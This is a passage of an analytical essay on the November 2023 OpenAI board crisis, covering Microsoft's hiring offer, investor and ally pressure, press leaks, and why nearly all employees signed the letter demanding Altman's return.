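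These messages show that Altman knew before he walked into OpenAI's offices on Sunday that Microsoft was ready to take in his team. He could therefore hold out for the directors' departure, while they may not have known how good his alternative was. The public learned of Microsoft's offer after the talks had failed, so it could look like a rescue after he had run out of options.

Microsoft's leaders had also formed a view of the dispute by then. At 7:31 on Sunday morning Scott emailed Nadella, Smith and others with the company's "best understanding" of the firing. He opened by writing that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). The Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft dealt mostly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI that weekend and had very little direct contact with the directors.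 Scott's explanation was partly right, since Sutskever did want Altman out. But anyone at Microsoft who relied on it would have seen the firing as a quarrel between two colleagues and known nothing about the independent directors' complaints.

After the board appointed Shear on Sunday evening, Nadella made the offer public. At 11:53 p.m. San Francisco time, he announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", and said in the same post that he looked forward to getting to know Shear. On Monday he told Swisher that there would be a place for anyone from OpenAI who wanted one, and Scott publicly repeated the promise early on Tuesday.

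### What the offer was worth

Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost about $25 billion to take in OpenAI's staff. Employees who left OpenAI would have lost shares they had been promised but did not yet own, so Microsoft calculated what it would take to replace those shares and match everyone's pay. For 770 people, that is an average of about $32 million each, though senior researchers would presumably have received far more than others.

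The sum was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged a higher figure of up to $29 billion at the trial. Microsoft never had to pay either amount, but it could have found the money. Its shareholders also seemed to like the plan. Microsoft's market value rose by $56 billion on the news that it was hiring Altman, according to the introduction to Swisher's interview.

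Besides money and computers, Microsoft's offer would have given Altman a licence to the work he had left behind at OpenAI. If he had founded a new company, he would have had to do without OpenAI's models. No other employer could have offered him that licence, because no other company had Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI.

The employees already had good outside options, but if they had gone to different companies, they would have lost their shares and stopped working together. Microsoft offered to replace the shares and keep the team together, which made it easier for employees to sign a letter threatening to resign. The plan still had weaknesses if they actually had to move. Nobody had signed contracts for 770 jobs, and people who had chosen a research lab of that size might not have enjoyed working for one of the largest companies in the world.

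Even so, the threat worked on the directors. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, quoted Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the charity's mission. She said it made the employees' threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner had a reason to describe the pressure as overwhelming, because she gave way to it, but she was one of the threat's targets and her account fits the timing. The board turned Altman down on Sunday and agreed to his return two days after the offer.

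### Did Microsoft steer the result?

Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. In his deposition he said that hiring Altman and the others "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he gave the jury the same reason, saying he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

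Nadella blamed the directors for explaining so little. He testified that their statement about Altman's candour "just didn't sort of suffice", because Microsoft had invested in the company and worked closely with its chief executive. He asked for specific incidents and got none, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. He suspected jealousy and poor communication. Murati and others also described the board's silence, so his complaint is probably true, although it also suited Microsoft as a defendant.

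McCauley remembered a discussion in which Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been". This is compatible with his denial, because he could make his wishes obvious without making a demand, and the directors knew how much OpenAI needed Microsoft. He was less consistent about how much he had spoken to them. He told Swisher that he "didn't engage with the OpenAI board" over the weekend, but later in the same interview mentioned "my conversations with them".

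Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had "methodically entrenched itself" in OpenAI through its contracts and then helped engineer a "coup" against the board. They said its approval rights were a form of control, and they cited Nadella's comments on candidates for the new board. Marc Toberoff, one of the lawyers, said that a chief executive with a duty to maximise Microsoft's profits had ended up vetting the directors of a charity.

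Steven Molo, another of Musk's lawyers, confronted Nadella with a boast Nadella had made to Swisher about OpenAI: "We are below them, above them, around them." Nadella said he had been talking about technology. The interview mostly supports him, because he immediately went on to describe tools and infrastructure that Microsoft built for OpenAI. But just before the boast, he had been talking about the "significant rights" that came with Microsoft's investment, so Molo's reading had some basis.

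Microsoft had no part in firing Altman, learned of it minutes beforehand, and began by backing Murati, so the evidence does not support the idea that it planned a coup. It is more convincing to argue that, once the board had fired Altman, Microsoft deliberately made it much harder to keep him out. Nadella may have wanted to keep the researchers away from Google, as he said, but the offer to hire them put the same pressure on the directors whatever his motive.

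The Competition and Markets Authority reached a similar conclusion, calling Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that he, his executives and the staff had also played important parts. The inquiry's main question was whether Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI to controlling it in the legal sense. By the time the regulator decided it had not, OpenAI depended less on Microsoft's computers. The finding on control is therefore a poor guide to the balance of power in 2023. The account of the five days is more useful, because the regulator could check what both companies said against documents from the time.

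### If Nadella had barely known him

If the board had fired a chief executive whom Nadella barely knew, Microsoft would still have had $13 billion in OpenAI and customers who relied on OpenAI's models. Nadella would still have wanted an explanation and tried to keep the researchers together. If they had threatened to leave, he would probably have offered them jobs eventually, because losing them to Google would have been just as bad.

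If Nadella had known Altman only by reputation, he would have had much less reason to put him in charge of a new laboratory. The board had just accused Altman of a lack of candour, and Microsoft would have needed to find out whether that was true before hiring him. Nadella relied on his own experience of Altman instead. By Monday he was telling Bloomberg that Altman would be working with Microsoft "irrespective" of where he was (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*), although he still did not know what Altman was supposed to have done.

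Nadella's experience with Altman was weaker evidence than he seems to have assumed. Altman needed Microsoft's money, so he had strong reasons to be honest with Nadella, or at least attentive to him. The directors complained about how Altman treated the people responsible for supervising him, a role Nadella had never held.

Checking would also have taken time, and even a few days' delay might have mattered. Shear would have had longer to talk to the staff, and the employees would have had to write their letter without a definite place to go. The employees might have won anyway, but Altman would have gone into Sunday's talks without having received Smith's message.

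Nadella's treatment of Shear is the closest comparison. He had never met Shear before Sunday night, and he was polite to him and promised to keep working with OpenAI while hiring Altman, the man Shear had replaced. The comparison is imperfect because hundreds of employees wanted to follow Altman and none yet had a reason to follow Shear. Even if Nadella had been an old friend of Shear's, he would have had to consider where the researchers were going.

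So Microsoft's money and its need for the staff are enough to explain why it intervened. The tie to Altman better explains why it acted so quickly and was ready to back him without hearing the other side. Its trust in him had limits when its own money was at risk. In the autumn of 2023, Altman had asked Nadella for billions of dollars more, and Nadella was at first willing. After the firing, Nadella and Microsoft reconsidered, according to four people familiar with the talks cited in The New York Times' *Microsoft and OpenAI's Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying*.

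## How did investors and Altman's friends press for his return?

OpenAI's venture capital investors had even less leverage over the board than Microsoft did. *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) lists Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz among the backers. Most had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023. Their money went to the people selling shares rather than to OpenAI, so they had no regular funding to cut off.

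Investors in OpenAI's commercial arm had bought a claim on OpenAI's future profits, with no control over the company. They also had to accept in writing that OpenAI's charter "always comes first", even if that cost them their whole stake, according to Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*. They could still threaten to sue, offer to fund a rival company, refuse to buy more shares, or lobby people who had more power than they did.

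### Threats to sue

By Saturday 18 November, Forbes was reporting that investors wanted to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power (Oreskovic, 2023, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*). Only Microsoft could have withheld the computing power. On Monday, Reuters reported that some investors were working with legal advisers (Tong, Hu and Godoy, *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*). One person told Mathews that several firms would probably contribute, although nobody could yet say what they would accuse the directors of. All of these reports relied on anonymous sources, and an investor can tell a journalist that he might sue without committing to do so.

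To win a lawsuit, the investors would have had to show that the directors owed them something, which was hard to reconcile with the written terms the investors had accepted. But an unnamed employee at one venture firm said that "the threat of the lawsuit was taken seriously" and had helped get OpenAI to negotiate, according to an account in Today in the Markets.

This claim comes from an investor who credits investors, and the timing gives it little support. Altman was already discussing a return on Saturday. The directors turned him down on Sunday night, after Forbes had published the threat, and gave way on Tuesday, after Microsoft's offer and the employee letter. No investor appears to have sued.

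Toner told the Wall Street Journal that December that an OpenAI lawyer had also warned the directors they would breach their duties if the company fell apart. She called this an "intimidation tactic" meant to make her restore Altman, Fortune (2023) reported, and replied that the mission came first. By her own account, Toner resisted the threat, though even a weak legal case can frighten someone who would have to spend years defending against it.

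There is less evidence of what Sequoia and Tiger Global did. The Information, a technology news site, reported on the Saturday that Tiger was among a group of investors pushing for Altman's reinstatement. It also reported that Sequoia was talking to Altman about his next steps and urging Microsoft's executives to help bring him back. Each claim came from a single anonymous source. Nadella had texted Altman early that morning, and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake, so Sequoia may only have been encouraging him to do what he was already doing.

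By Monday the venture firms' interests had diverged from Microsoft's. If the staff moved to Microsoft, it would keep the researchers, while the other investors would own shares in a company that had lost them. Beltran (2023) explained the firms' continued efforts to reinstate Altman this way, noting that his move to Microsoft could make OpenAI worthless. A new start-up would have hurt them similarly, and the New York Times, citing three anonymous sources, reported on Saturday that Altman and Brockman were pitching one to investors. But a firm that already owned part of OpenAI had good reason to prefer Altman's return, and to fund a rival only if that failed.

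### Thrive and the $86 billion share sale

Thrive had more leverage than the other firms because it had not yet paid for the shares it planned to buy. In October 2023 it agreed to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, almost three times the $29 billion valuation from that spring. Thrive had invested nearly $130 million at the earlier price, according to *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023), a profile of the firm's founder. At the new price that stake would be worth about $385 million on paper.

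According to a summary on Best of AI, the buyers were to purchase up to $1 billion of stock, mostly or entirely from employees and existing investors, and Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, was expected to put in about $100 million. Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI “boardroom coup” that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December. The board fired Altman about two weeks before employees expected to be able to sell.

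Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages but had not closed. By Monday, Fortune expected it to collapse unless Altman came back. A 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that Thrive had put its purchase on hold and had suggested that it would go through only if he returned.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave a gentler account on the record. He phoned Joshua Kushner, Thrive's founder, within an hour of learning about the firing and expected a panicked investor. Instead, he told Shontell, Kushner asked how he was and what he could do to help. They spoke around the clock for the next five days, and Lightcap called him "a support system for me". (Lightcap said this for a flattering profile of a man whose money his colleagues were waiting for.)

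Both accounts can be true. Kushner didn't need to threaten anyone, because every employee with shares to sell could work out what Altman's absence might do to the price. Buying shares from employees is also risky, because the buyer would be among the last to be paid if the company failed. A careful investor who had never met Altman would probably have stopped too, once the chief executive was replaced and senior researchers started to resign.

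With Altman back, the sale went ahead. OpenAI gave employees an extra month to decide whether to take part, and in February 2024 Trusted Insight (2024) carried a report of the deal at the same $86 billion valuation. Although the board had publicly questioned Altman's honesty, the buyers do not seem to have asked for a discount. They were evidently more worried about losing him and his staff than about the board's criticism.

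The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, and the charity would not have received the money, so the sale itself gave them little reason to change their minds, but it mattered to them because of the employees. Hagey said in an interview summarised in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* that employees were "looking at millions of dollars each" and thought their equity would be worthless without Altman, who managed the relationships with investors. Altman's ties are hard to separate from the employees' money, because those ties were part of what made the shares valuable.

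### How Altman came to know them

Many of these relationships went back to Y Combinator, which gives startups advice and a little money in return for a small stake, then introduces them to investors. Altman joined its first group of founders in 2005 with Loopt, a location-sharing app that Sequoia later invested in. Emmett Shear was in the same group. Both became part-time partners at Y Combinator in 2011, and Altman was its president from 2014 to 2019.

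That job made him a broker between founders who wanted to meet investors and investors who wanted early access to the best founders, so both had reasons to stay on good terms with him. According to a 2016 profile in The New Yorker, he also raised a $21 million fund, much of it from the investor Peter Thiel, and put three-quarters of the fund into Y Combinator companies.

Altman had advised Brian Chesky at Y Combinator in 2009, when Airbnb was a tiny start-up. *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that by 2022 the roles had reversed, and Chesky sometimes spent three hours every other week telling Altman what to do next and what he was getting wrong. This was a strong tie by Granovetter's definition, and it existed well before the crisis.

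Kushner met Altman around 2011 and kept in touch for more than a decade before he could invest in OpenAI. In March 2022 they went for a walk at a private conference in Arizona. Altman listed the reasons why OpenAI might fail, including Microsoft's large claim on it, and Kushner said he wanted to invest anyway. When Altman next needed venture money, he called Kushner first.

Hagey calls fundraising Altman's "true superpower". Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), for which she interviewed about 260 people, also covers his years of fundraising. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account of Hao's book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, describes Altman as able to turn laboratory research into something Silicon Valley's investors wanted to support. As long as he kept them investing, researchers could train larger models and employees could hope to sell their shares.

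Altman's allies also knew one another. Ron Conway, a veteran start-up investor, had backed Airbnb early and had introduced Kushner to the founder of Instagram. Chesky was a friend of Shear's. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who worked in the Clinton White House, had run policy at Airbnb. The group resembled Coleman's diamond merchants in that anyone who helped Altman, or refused to, could expect the others to hear of it. The directors had no comparable group to call on, although D'Angelo knew many of the same people.

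### What his friends did

When the directors told Altman he was fired, he asked, "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive, according to a reconstruction in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Within hours he had changed his mind. In a January 2025 interview, he said his first thought had been to start another AI company.

Chesky and Conway helped talk him out of it. Chesky told him, "You should be willing to fight back at least a little more." The New York Times reconstructed that conversation from unnamed sources, and Futurism retold it. Altman later wrote that the two men had worked around the clock and "stopped me from making several mistakes". He was "reasonably confident" that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them.

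Altman's public thank-you is the best evidence that friendship changed anyone's decision that weekend, in this case his own. If he had committed to a new company on Friday night, employees would have had to choose between following him and keeping their shares, and the directors could have looked for a successor without negotiating with him. He may have exaggerated because he was thanking people publicly, and he had other reasons to fight, since colleagues were resigning and investors wanted him back. He also did not drop the idea of a new company at once, because The Information still described it on Saturday as his alternative if the talks failed.

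Chesky also acted as a go-between. In a CNBC interview in June 2024, he said that the hardest moment came when Shear took over, because the board had led Altman to expect reinstatement. Rogelberg reported that Chesky, a friend of Shear's, then helped arrange conversations between Shear, Altman and the company. Chesky probably made these conversations easier, but Shear and Altman could have talked without him. They had known each other since 2005, and Shear needed to speak to Altman because most of the staff were threatening to leave.

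Conway's private role is less clear. Altman praised Conway's advice and use of his contacts but didn't name the people Conway called. The New Yorker reported that Lehane joined the strategy calls and urged Altman to campaign aggressively on social media. Lehane went to work for OpenAI in 2024.

Chesky did far more than most people do for a friend who has lost his job. Some other friends offered only kindness. Shivon Zilis, the former director, texted Altman on the day of the firing that she hoped he was all right and that she had no idea what was going on. Her message later became an exhibit in the Musk trial.

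### The contest over the public story

The board published one short statement and added nothing to it for most of the weekend. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI declined to explain what Altman had been less than candid about, while Altman posted that he had loved his time there and Brockman wrote that the two of them were "shocked and saddened". Brockman also described the calls in which the board had removed them, while the directors said almost nothing publicly about what had happened that Friday.

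Well-known people took Altman's side within hours. Conway called the firing a "Board coup" and compared it with Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985, according to Fortune (2023). The Irish Times (2023) reported that Chesky and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also posted their support. None of them could have known the board's reasons, so they were endorsing Altman rather than judging the evidence.

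Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to back OpenAI, put pressure on the directors themselves. He wrote that they had "set back the promise of artificial intelligence". On the Monday he publicly praised someone, apparently Sutskever, for speaking openly, wished that the rest of the board would do the same, and asked whether the board's meeting had been legal. The legal point was poor, because the bylaws did not require a meeting. His praise made more sense as pressure, because it signaled that any director who changed sides would be warmly welcomed.

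The most damaging document for the board was a memo that Lightcap sent to OpenAI employees on Saturday morning. He wrote that the board's decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. The memo reached Axios the same day. An accusation of dishonesty tends to make people suspect a hidden scandal, and Lightcap had told them there wasn't one. The Irish Times reported that the memo gave Altman's supporters more confidence. But the memo was incomplete, because some of the directors' complaints concerned what Altman had told them about safety reviews.

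Several leaks about the negotiations followed. On Saturday afternoon, The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign. That night, The Information obtained a memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was "optimistic" about Altman's return. Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, replied with a blue heart. On Sunday, Bloomberg reported that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, was likely to join a new board.

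Whoever the sources were, nearly all of these press reports made Altman's return look likely. Such reports can help bring about what they predict. An executive who expects the old boss back by Monday has little reason to be seen helping the new one, and an employee risks less by demanding his return. The directors could have weakened this effect by briefing journalists themselves, but they would have had to say more about their reasons for firing Altman than they were willing to.

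Some of the press briefing was hostile to the directors. The clearest example involving a personal contact of Altman's is The New Yorker's report that Chesky gave a journalist damaging information about them. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Altman's allies also did much to spread a false story that effective altruism was behind the firing, exploiting the bad reputation of the movement, whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Two of the directors had links to the movement, which made the story easy to believe. Mowshowitz shares those worries, so he is not a neutral judge, but the directors' later testimony was mostly about lying and oversight, which supports his view that the story was false.

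The campaign did not persuade the directors. They rejected Altman on Sunday after two days of campaigning, and by the end of Monday they had not changed their minds, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The campaign may have had more effect on employees, who had heard Altman's side repeatedly and received few facts from the board. But their colleagues and concern about their shares could also have influenced them, and nobody has shown that a post by Conway or Khosla persuaded any of them to sign the letter.

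## Why did almost every employee sign the letter?

Unlike Altman's investors and friends, OpenAI's employees could stop building the models. On Monday 20 November, nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave. The directors had held out through a weekend of phone calls and publicity, but they agreed to Altman's return the day after the letter.

### What the employees asked for

The signers wanted every director to resign and the board to bring back Altman and Brockman. They also asked for two new "lead independent directors", suggesting Bret Taylor and the former director Will Hurd. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's new group at Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the closing lines, in which the signers promised to act "imminently".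 They set no date, and the words "may choose" did not commit anyone to resigning.

Most of the employees' complaints were about the board's conduct. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) reports that they accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and giving no specific examples of what Altman had done. The signers also objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days, "against the best interests of the company" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). The most damaging charge was that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

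The directors could defend that remark in principle, because they ran a charity with a duty to humanity, and closing an AI company could be right if it were dangerous enough. But the employees still did not know what Altman was supposed to have done, so to them it must have sounded as if the directors did not much care whether the company survived.

It is unclear who organised the letter. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it, but named neither the firm nor her source. If she was right, the investors' campaign reached further into the company than their public statements suggest, but that wouldn't explain why hundreds of people signed.

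### From 505 names to about 745

Employees signed quickly. Shontell reported more than 500 signatures at 8:39 a.m. San Francisco time, less than nine hours after Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman. An early count was 505, or about two-thirds of the staff. The Decoder (2023) reported that later on Monday one employee, Lilian Weng, posted a figure of about 650, and another, Will Depue, posted 730. The Irish Times carried a Financial Times count of 747 out of 770 by the end of the day.

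Reports differ on how many people signed. *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (Allyn, 2023) gave 702 on the following Friday, which may have been an older count, and other tallies put the total at 738 or 745. The final share was therefore between 91% and 97%, and even on the lowest count only 68 people had not signed. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* noted.

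### Loyalty, anger and money

Some employees were clearly devoted to Altman. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, quit on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. They gave up their jobs, so their resignations are better evidence of conviction than a signature on the letter. On Saturday night most of the staff publicly backed Altman and Brockman, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries. Many posted heart emojis, which Information Age reported meant they were willing to follow Altman to a new company.

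Altman said in a 2023 interview that he still approved every hire, which gave him a connection of sorts even with employees he rarely saw. The directors had no comparable connection. Staff could once talk to them at office hours, but these lapsed during the pandemic, according to an account of Karen Hao's book in China Entrepreneur magazine (中国企业家杂志).

But people could sign without being loyal to Altman. Murati, who had been complaining about him for at least a year, was the first to sign, according to the same account. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises a Business Insider report in which one employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Several prominent signers left within a year (Fortune, 2024), although they may have changed their minds about Altman after signing.

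Anger at the board is easier to document. About two hours after the announcement, OpenAI held an all-staff meeting, where Murati read out a question about whether a specific incident had led to the firing. According to Hao, Sutskever replied that he couldn't give details and that people should reread the board's statement. Even Emmett Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, wrote that they had handled the removal "very badly". Tammy Madsen, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told Abrams and Williams that the leadership had lost employees' trust by communicating poorly.

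The missing explanation doesn't seem to have been the employees' only concern. On Monday, Shear promised to hire an independent investigator who would report within 30 days. The employees could have waited for the findings before deciding whether they wanted Altman back, but most signed anyway. They may not have trusted an inquiry under this board, and they may also have doubted that much of the company would be left in 30 days.

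Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman returned, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". The fear that OpenAI would collapse could have persuaded even employees who did not care about their shares to sign. A researcher who had joined to make AI safer, for example, would have had little influence at a laboratory most of its staff had left.

For most employees, though, the company's collapse would also have been a financial disaster. Base salaries typically started at about $300,000, and a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail's summary. Many employees had been counting on the tender offer, which the firing had put in doubt. Most of the staff had held equity since OpenAI created its commercial arm, while far fewer could have known Altman well. Money therefore explains better than friendship why support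 for the letter grew from a majority to near-unanimity.

Employees also took their lead from managers. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives had threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. An engineer with no inside information could reasonably assume that the people who worked most closely with Altman knew whether he deserved to be fired. That assumption was misleading here, because Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, and few of their colleagues can have known that the two had supplied much of the evidence against him.

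### The people who did not sign

On Tuesday 21 November, an anonymous letter from people describing themselves as former employees appeared online. It urged the directors to hold firm. Musk shared it with his followers. Gizmodo printed the full text and warned that there was no evidence it was genuine, but Allyn quoted it as the work of former employees.

Its writers accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation" and claimed that staff turnover had been about 50% between January 2018 and July 2020. They wanted Shear's investigator to go back to August 2018 and take private statements from former employees. They believed the remaining employees stayed loyal because they feared retribution and held profit participation units, the form of equity OpenAI gave its staff.

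Even if the letter was genuine, its writers may not have known much about the staff of 2023, because OpenAI had grown greatly since the period they described. It is also unclear how many people wrote it. Their explanation partly matches what current staff told Business Insider about money and pressure from colleagues. But the letter came out on the day the board gave in, so it had little chance to influence anyone.

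Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign the employees' letter, later said there had been pressure to sign. He agreed that the directors should have resigned but objected to some of the details. Whether an employee signed did not necessarily show whether they supported Altman or the board.

The pressure to sign grew as more people signed. When 505 people had signed, 265 had not. By the time 745 had signed, only 25 were left, and if Altman returned, he and every manager could work out who they were. That made holding out uncomfortable even without threats.

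### What a matching offer changed

Microsoft's $25 billion estimate works out to about $32 million for each of 770 employees, but that average is misleading. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella testified the money would have covered Altman, his leadership team and many of the employees, so it may not have covered all 770. Equity is also very unequal. If the 70 most senior people had accounted for $200 million each, or $14 billion in total, the other 700 would have averaged less than $16 million.

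Many employees had much less than that. If an engineer received the typical $2 million package in the spring of 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion, it would have been worth about $6 million at that autumn's $86 billion valuation. For simplicity, this example assumes that she would have lost all of it by resigning.

Suppose the board refuses to give way and so many people leave that OpenAI's shares lose three-quarters of their value. The engineer then has to decide whether to carry out her threat.

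| What she does if the board holds firm | What her equity is worth |
|---|---|
| Stays at OpenAI | $1.5 million |
| Leaves, and nobody replaces her shares | $0 |
| Leaves, and Microsoft replaces them in full | $6 million |
| Leaves, with an even chance that Microsoft replaces them | $3 million on average |

Without a matching offer from Microsoft, quitting would cost the employee $1.5 million. With one, she would expect to come out ahead if she thought Microsoft was more than 25% likely to honor it. If she expected OpenAI's shares to hold half their value, that likelihood would have to be above 50%. The offer was therefore most attractive to people who already expected the company to collapse, and every new signature gave them more reason to expect it.

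The financial explanation has a limit, because if Altman comes back, the engineer keeps her $6 million whether or not she signed. With hundreds of names already on the letter, hers would hardly change the odds. If her signature raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth about $4,500 to her, a thousandth of the $4.5 million difference between the two outcomes. She had a strong financial reason to hope the letter would work but only a weak one to sign it herself. Since signing had almost no downside, a weak reason may have been enough, but loyalty, anger or the wish not to stand out could easily have mattered more.

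### How two signatures can become nine

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Mark Granovetter studied how people decide whether to join a crowd. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of five waits until five others have acted.

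Suppose ten colleagues are deciding whether to sign a letter. Two will sign whatever anyone else does. The third will sign once two people have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never sign. After the first two sign, the third does too, then the fourth, and this continues until nine people have signed.

| | Thresholds of the ten colleagues | Final signatures |
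|---|---|---|
| First team | 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 9 |
| Second team | 0, 0, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 2 |

In the second team, the third person is slightly more cautious and waits for three signatures instead of two. Nobody else signs first, so the letter stops at two names. An outsider would conclude that the first team overwhelmingly supported the letter and the second opposed it, although their opinions were almost identical. In both teams, only two people felt strongly enough to sign on their own.

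The 97% figure therefore counts everyone who preferred signing to not signing when most of their colleagues had signed or seemed about to, whether or not they were convinced. Nobody measured how many would have signed a letter with no other signatures, though that number may have been much higher than in the example.

Employees with a high threshold, who signed only after many others had, weren't necessarily cowardly or conformist. Some probably waited because a long list made it harder for the board to punish anyone. Others may have wanted to stay at OpenAI as long as their colleagues did, and changed their minds when it looked as if most of them would leave. The hearts employees posted on Saturday night had also given everyone a rough idea of the likely support, so few people had to sign without knowing whether others would follow.

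The letter grew from 505 signatures to 747 in one day. This could have been the chain reaction in Granovetter's model, or most employees could have made up their minds over the weekend and some only saw the letter when they woke up. Telling these apart would require knowing who signed in the first hour and why, but two-thirds of the company had signed by the time of the first press reports.

### Would they really have left?

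The threat to join Microsoft was at least partly a bluff. A former employee described it that way to Business Insider, and a current one said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they called the slowest of the big technology companies. According to Sohail's summary, Microsoft's promise to match OpenAI employees' pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted Microsoft would pay for the equity they would lose. The Decoder reported that Nadella said on Monday that OpenAI's employees were in the process of coming on board, but he did not explain what that meant.

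Nadella might have had trouble keeping the promise. Microsoft had laid off more than 10,000 people that year and frozen salaries, and hundreds of its own employees were reportedly furious that newcomers from OpenAI would keep their much higher pay.

These accounts have weaknesses too. The employees spoke anonymously and after Altman had won, when it was easy to say they had never meant to leave. They also didn't estimate how many of their colleagues would have moved. On that Monday, some of them may not have known what they would do if the board refused the letter's demands.

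Nadella took the threat of a mass departure from OpenAI seriously. He testified that it had worried him, according to Courthouse News. He also said he did not want recruiters to poach the employees, Luciano-Adams reported, which suggests that he did not expect all of them to choose Microsoft. He had an interest in presenting Microsoft's job offer as a rescue, but the company had also worked out what it would cost to hire them.

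Employers other than Microsoft were already making offers. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly promised to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned. He extended the offer to employees on US visas, who risked more by quitting because their right to stay in the country could depend on having a job. Researchers who did not intend to join Microsoft could therefore still be serious about leaving OpenAI.

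The directors had reason to worry even if most of the 745 signers were bluffing. If one in five had left, OpenAI would have lost 149 people, and those with the best offers were likely to be the researchers it most needed. Their departure would have made staying less attractive to everyone else, so resignations could have spread as the signatures had. The board could find out how many people were bluffing only by refusing their demands, and if many had then left, it would have had little chance of getting them back.

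Jo-Ellen Pozner, another management professor at Santa Clara, thought the board still needed to tell the staff that its decision, however unpopular, was right for OpenAI's mission. By then the board would have had to win over hundreds of people who had already signed a letter calling it incompetent. Its task would have been much easier on Friday afternoon, because if a convincing explanation had made just a few of the early signers hesitate, the others might have kept waiting.

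## Where did the board look for support after the firing?

After firing Altman, the directors needed someone to run OpenAI whom both the staff and Microsoft would accept. Over the weekend they tried Murati, approached at least two outsiders, discussed a merger with a competitor and finally appointed Emmett Shear. They were also talking to Altman for much of that time. On the Sunday he texted Murati to ask why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", so they had apparently kept his return open while they looked for a replacement.

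### Mira Murati

Murati could have given the directors most of what they lacked. The staff knew her, and Nadella had promised her Microsoft's support by name in his first statement after the firing. She also knew some of the complaints about Altman firsthand. If she had told employees on the Friday that she had raised them herself, the board would have had a witness inside the company.

Toner testified that Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, Field reported. Toner thought Murati did not understand that "she had a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself". The directors were waiting for Murati to vouch for them, but she first wanted a justification she could repeat to her colleagues.

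By Sunday, Murati had used her new position to rehire Altman. He texted her to ask whether D'Angelo knew, and she said yes. The board replaced her when she moved to bring Altman back, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026). The directors now needed a new chief executive within hours and could no longer count on anyone in OpenAI's management.

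### Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang

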